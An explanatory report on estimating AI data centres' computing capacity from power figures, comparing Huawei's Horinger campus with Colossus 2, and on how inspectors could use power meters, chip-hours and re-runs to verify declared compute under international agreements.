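Facility power here means capacity, the most that the site can draw. Dividing it by PUE removes the share used by cooling and power delivery and leaves IT power, the power available to computing equipment. Host processors and networks use some of that, and the AI chips get the rest. Multiplying the chips' power by their rated operations per joule gives the site's peak computing rate, and multiplying that by utilisation gives the average rate.

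A forecaster who starts from metered power instead of capacity needs to adjust the estimate. Chips often draw less than their rated power, so a given meter reading can represent more chips than the ratings suggest. If the chips average 60% of their rated power, the forecaster has to divide the result by 0.6, or the estimate will be 40% too low.

### Where Epoch AI gets its inputs

Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Most of their owners don't publish the necessary figures, so the group relies heavily on cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model, based on hundreds of cooling products, that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its size and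 its fans. The group then calculates:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

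Misidentifying the cooling equipment can ruin the estimate. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts applied the cooling-tower model to air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Where they had another estimate, the model's results were 77% to 118% of it, but they had tuned the model partly on those cases. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

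Outsiders can check power estimates against permits and company statements. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Most of the other inputs are defaults. Epoch AI uses a "peak PUE", the ratio of facility capacity to IT capacity, of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Peak PUE should be slightly higher than the yearly average, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumes that IT power is 1.74 times the power of the AI chips, so the chips get 57% of it. If it doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from what the owner had recently bought. A known chip count gives a more reliable estimate than cooling equipment does, but is harder to find.

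Outsiders can reproduce only some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis sells a competing model and keeps it private. Its article *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) says that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. The article also advertises the company's model, so it may overstate the disagreement, but even half that difference would be a serious problem for a forecaster.

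### Horinger and Colossus 2

Power is an especially misleading guide to computation when two sites use different chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) compares Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre by computing capacity.

The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. In the other two, they found four finished buildings with dense cooling and estimated their IT power at 286 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the capacities of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts) are roughly consistent with this estimate. Satellite images showed fans blurred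 by motion, which suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's current IT power at 170 megawatts. It leaves out the building that hadn't opened and assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the area. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were in those racks, allowing four months between sale and installation. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes the number of Nvidia chips from a company filing and checks it against the cooling equipment.

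| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| AI chips | 113,000 | about 440,000 | 26% |
| Peak 8-bit operations per joule of IT energy | 0.94 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 40% |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 7% |

Horinger has 18% of the power, and its equipment does 40% as many operations per joule, so it has 7% of the computing capacity. A forecaster who knew only the 170 megawatts and assumed Nvidia's latest chips would overestimate Horinger's capacity by a factor of 2.5. A forecaster who made the same assumption but inferred 286 megawatts from the cooling would overestimate it by a factor of four.

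The 7% is quite uncertain. Cottier and Bye estimate Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed), with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That interval is 3% to 13% of Epoch AI's central estimate for Colossus 2. The figure also depends on Huawei's own disclosures, which put its main chip, the Ascend 910C, at 0.76 of an H100. Even so, the top of the interval is below the 18% that comparing megawatts would give.

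The same problem can arise at a single site as its owner adds newer chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts today and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028, which is 2.7 times as much capacity per megawatt. The site with the most power also doesn't always have the most computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts, more than Colossus 2.

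Forecasting computation from power requires a trend in efficiency as well as in power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven months, which implies that computing capacity per watt at the leading sites grows by about 43% a year. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year, which implies that its capacity per watt grew by about 33% a year. At those rates, a forecaster who held efficiency constant would underestimate computing capacity by a factor of two to three after three years.

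### A range for an unknown site

Suppose a forecaster knows that a site has 100 megawatts of facility power and nothing else about it. Plausible low and high values for each input give this range:

| Input | Low estimate | High estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of IT power reaching AI chips | 50% | 65% | 1.3 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per joule of chip energy | 1.6 trillion | 4.0 trillion | 2.5 |
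| Utilisation | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| **Operations per second** | **5.7 × 10¹⁸** | **1.2 × 10²⁰** | **21** |

The low share comes from the power ratings of an H100 server, and the high share comes from Google's measurements of its own machines. The operations per joule are those of Horinger and Colossus 2, assuming that 57% of IT power reaches the chips. Epoch AI assumed 10% utilisation for ChatGPT, and the European Commission assumed 50% in its example of a training run. Both percentages are of the 16-bit peak, so a site that calculates in 16 bits could fall below the low estimate.

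Over 90 days, the site would perform between 4.4 × 10²⁵ and 9.2 × 10²⁶ operations. California's threshold of 10²⁶ is within that range, so the forecaster couldn't tell whether a training run that used the whole site would exceed it.

The four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a likelier range of 1.0 × 10¹⁹ to 6.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a factor of 2.6 on either side of the middle. If the power figure came from satellite images, its error would widen the range slightly.

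Learning the chip type would narrow the range from 21-fold to about eightfold. If the forecaster also learned that the site was training a model at 40% to 50% utilisation, the range would shrink to twofold. Knowing the exact PUE would narrow it by a factor of only 1.3, so refining the power figure helps little until the forecaster knows the chip type and how the chips are being used.

### Why capacity is not work done

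Epoch AI's figures for data centres describe the equipment's peak performance. The organisation says average power consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Multiplying peak operations by 70% would still overstate the computation done, since a lightly loaded server uses nearly as much power as a busy one. Baker and colleagues say that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%.

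ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* shows how much an estimate of installed chips can depend on assumptions about their use. It estimates that serving all of China's AI inference takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Dividing by an assumed 55% utilisation gives 431,000, and adding chips for training brings the total to about 558,000. It then assumes that only 20% of the country's installed chips are operating at any moment, which raises the total to 2.8 million.

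That is very close to the 2.7 million that a colleague at ChinaTalk calculated separately from chip shipments and other supply data. But the author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the share of chips in operation, which would give estimates from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

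Peak operations also don't show how much inference a site can serve. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold while its peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Epoch AI estimated this by modelling how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips all affect that number.

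By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. In a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half what Epoch AI had modelled. The 7% figure for Horinger compares peak operations, so the site's share of Colossus 2's inference capacity could be quite different.

A site's capacity is also a poor guide to how much any one developer or model uses. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division all use Colossus 2. A forecaster who doesn't know how they divide it can treat the site's capacity only as an upper limit on what a single training run there could use.

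### Three ways to account for chip use

An inspector with access to the site can replace many of these guesses with measurements. Baker and colleagues describe three ways of using sensors outside the chips to check how much of the chips' total use the declared work accounts for. All three require a separate check that the declared work took place.

| | Total use | Use explained by declared work | Main assumption |
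|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | hours that chips were active | declared operations divided by what an efficient chip does in an hour | the operator ran the work efficiently |
| Option B | operations the chips executed, estimated from sensors such as power meters | declared operations, with an allowance for repeated ones | the inspector knows the energy per operation and how much the chips repeated |
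| Option C | hours that chips were active | hours in which power or data traffic followed the pattern expected from declared work | the pattern reliably identifies the work |

Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the inspector assumes 50% utilisation, the honestly declared run should have taken 6.7 million chip-hours, which leaves 6% of the total unexplained. At 60%, it should have taken 5.6 million, which leaves 22% unexplained. Baker and colleagues want the inspector to assume a high utilisation so that the check is strict, but they recognise that an honest operator with inefficient software could then fail. They suggest basing the value on what similar clusters have achieved and helping operators to reach it.

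If the chips drew 700 watts throughout, they used 5.0 gigawatt-hours. At 1.1 picojoules per executed operation, that is 1.65 × 10²⁵ operations, 37% more than the operator declared. Recomputation could explain nearly all of the difference. A training run that repeated its whole forward pass would have executed 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 97% of the estimate, compared with 73% if the inspector didn't allow for recomputation.

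Inference is simpler in this respect because it has no backward pass that would give chips a reason to recompute intermediate results. Baker and colleagues therefore assume by default that chips execute exactly as many operations as the model requires, which removes the allowance from Option B. This assumption doesn't always hold, because padding and speculative decoding also add operations.

The inspector can also combine Options A and B for inference, but less easily for training. Option A assumes that training ran as efficiently as possible, which usually involves repeating some computation. This conflicts with the strictest form of Option B, which assumes that the chips repeated none.

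Option B still needs a figure for the energy per operation, which is harder to determine for inference than for training. Baker and colleagues think a model could predict it with small error bars for a given workload, but they don't claim that anyone has built one. The weather can also have an effect. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

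If the inspector doesn't know the workload, a power reading may only narrow the number of operations to a few possibilities, such as one figure for training and another for inference. The operator would then have to show the results of one of those workloads.

In **Option C**, the inspector compares the measured power pattern with an expected one instead of converting energy into operations. The inspector can get the expected pattern by running the declared work on similar hardware in a secure cluster, or the operator can calculate it. Researchers still need to test how far an inspector could trust a match.

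### Adding chip-hours, re-runs and finer meters

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone give only a loose estimate of the amount of computation, and that additional checks tighten it.

Counting chip-hours is the easiest of these checks. The meter only has to show whether a chip is active, so a calibration error of 5% hardly matters. Even a poor sensor could tell whether an A100 is idle and drawing 55 watts or busy and drawing 300. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to the servers, and note that the industry already bills customers by the chip-hour.

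The difficult case is a chip that has a model loaded but no requests to answer. The L40S in the university study drew three times as much power in that state as with no program loaded. If the inspector counted those hours as active, an honest chatbot service with quiet nights could have trouble explaining them. To leave them out, the inspector would need meters precise enough to distinguish a chip waiting for requests from one doing light work.

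An inspector can check the results an operator reported by re-running a sample of the declared work on trusted machines and comparing the outputs. During the re-run, the inspector can also count the operations directly, using software or the chip's own counters, instead of relying on a formula.

The same model can give slightly different outputs on different hardware or software, so it used to seem doubtful that inference could be repeated exactly. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact repetition, besides the need to use the same model and inputs, and conclude that relatively straightforward methods can remove each one. To check energy as well, an inspector would have to reproduce the original batch sizes.

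With finer metering, the inspector has less power from other equipment to subtract. Based on Epoch AI's power ratings for the H100, a 10% error in estimating the power of everything except the GPU causes an 11% error in the GPU's power with a building meter and an 8% error with a server meter. A meter on the GPU requires no subtraction. More frequent readings would also separate busy periods from idle ones and supply the patterns that Option C needs. Neither improvement makes the energy per operation steadier, so finer meters help most when the inspector already knows the workload.

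Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Five include monitoring power consumption to find undeclared data centres, and four include measurements outside the chips at declared ones. Only three include re-running declared work, and all three also include the measurements outside the chips.
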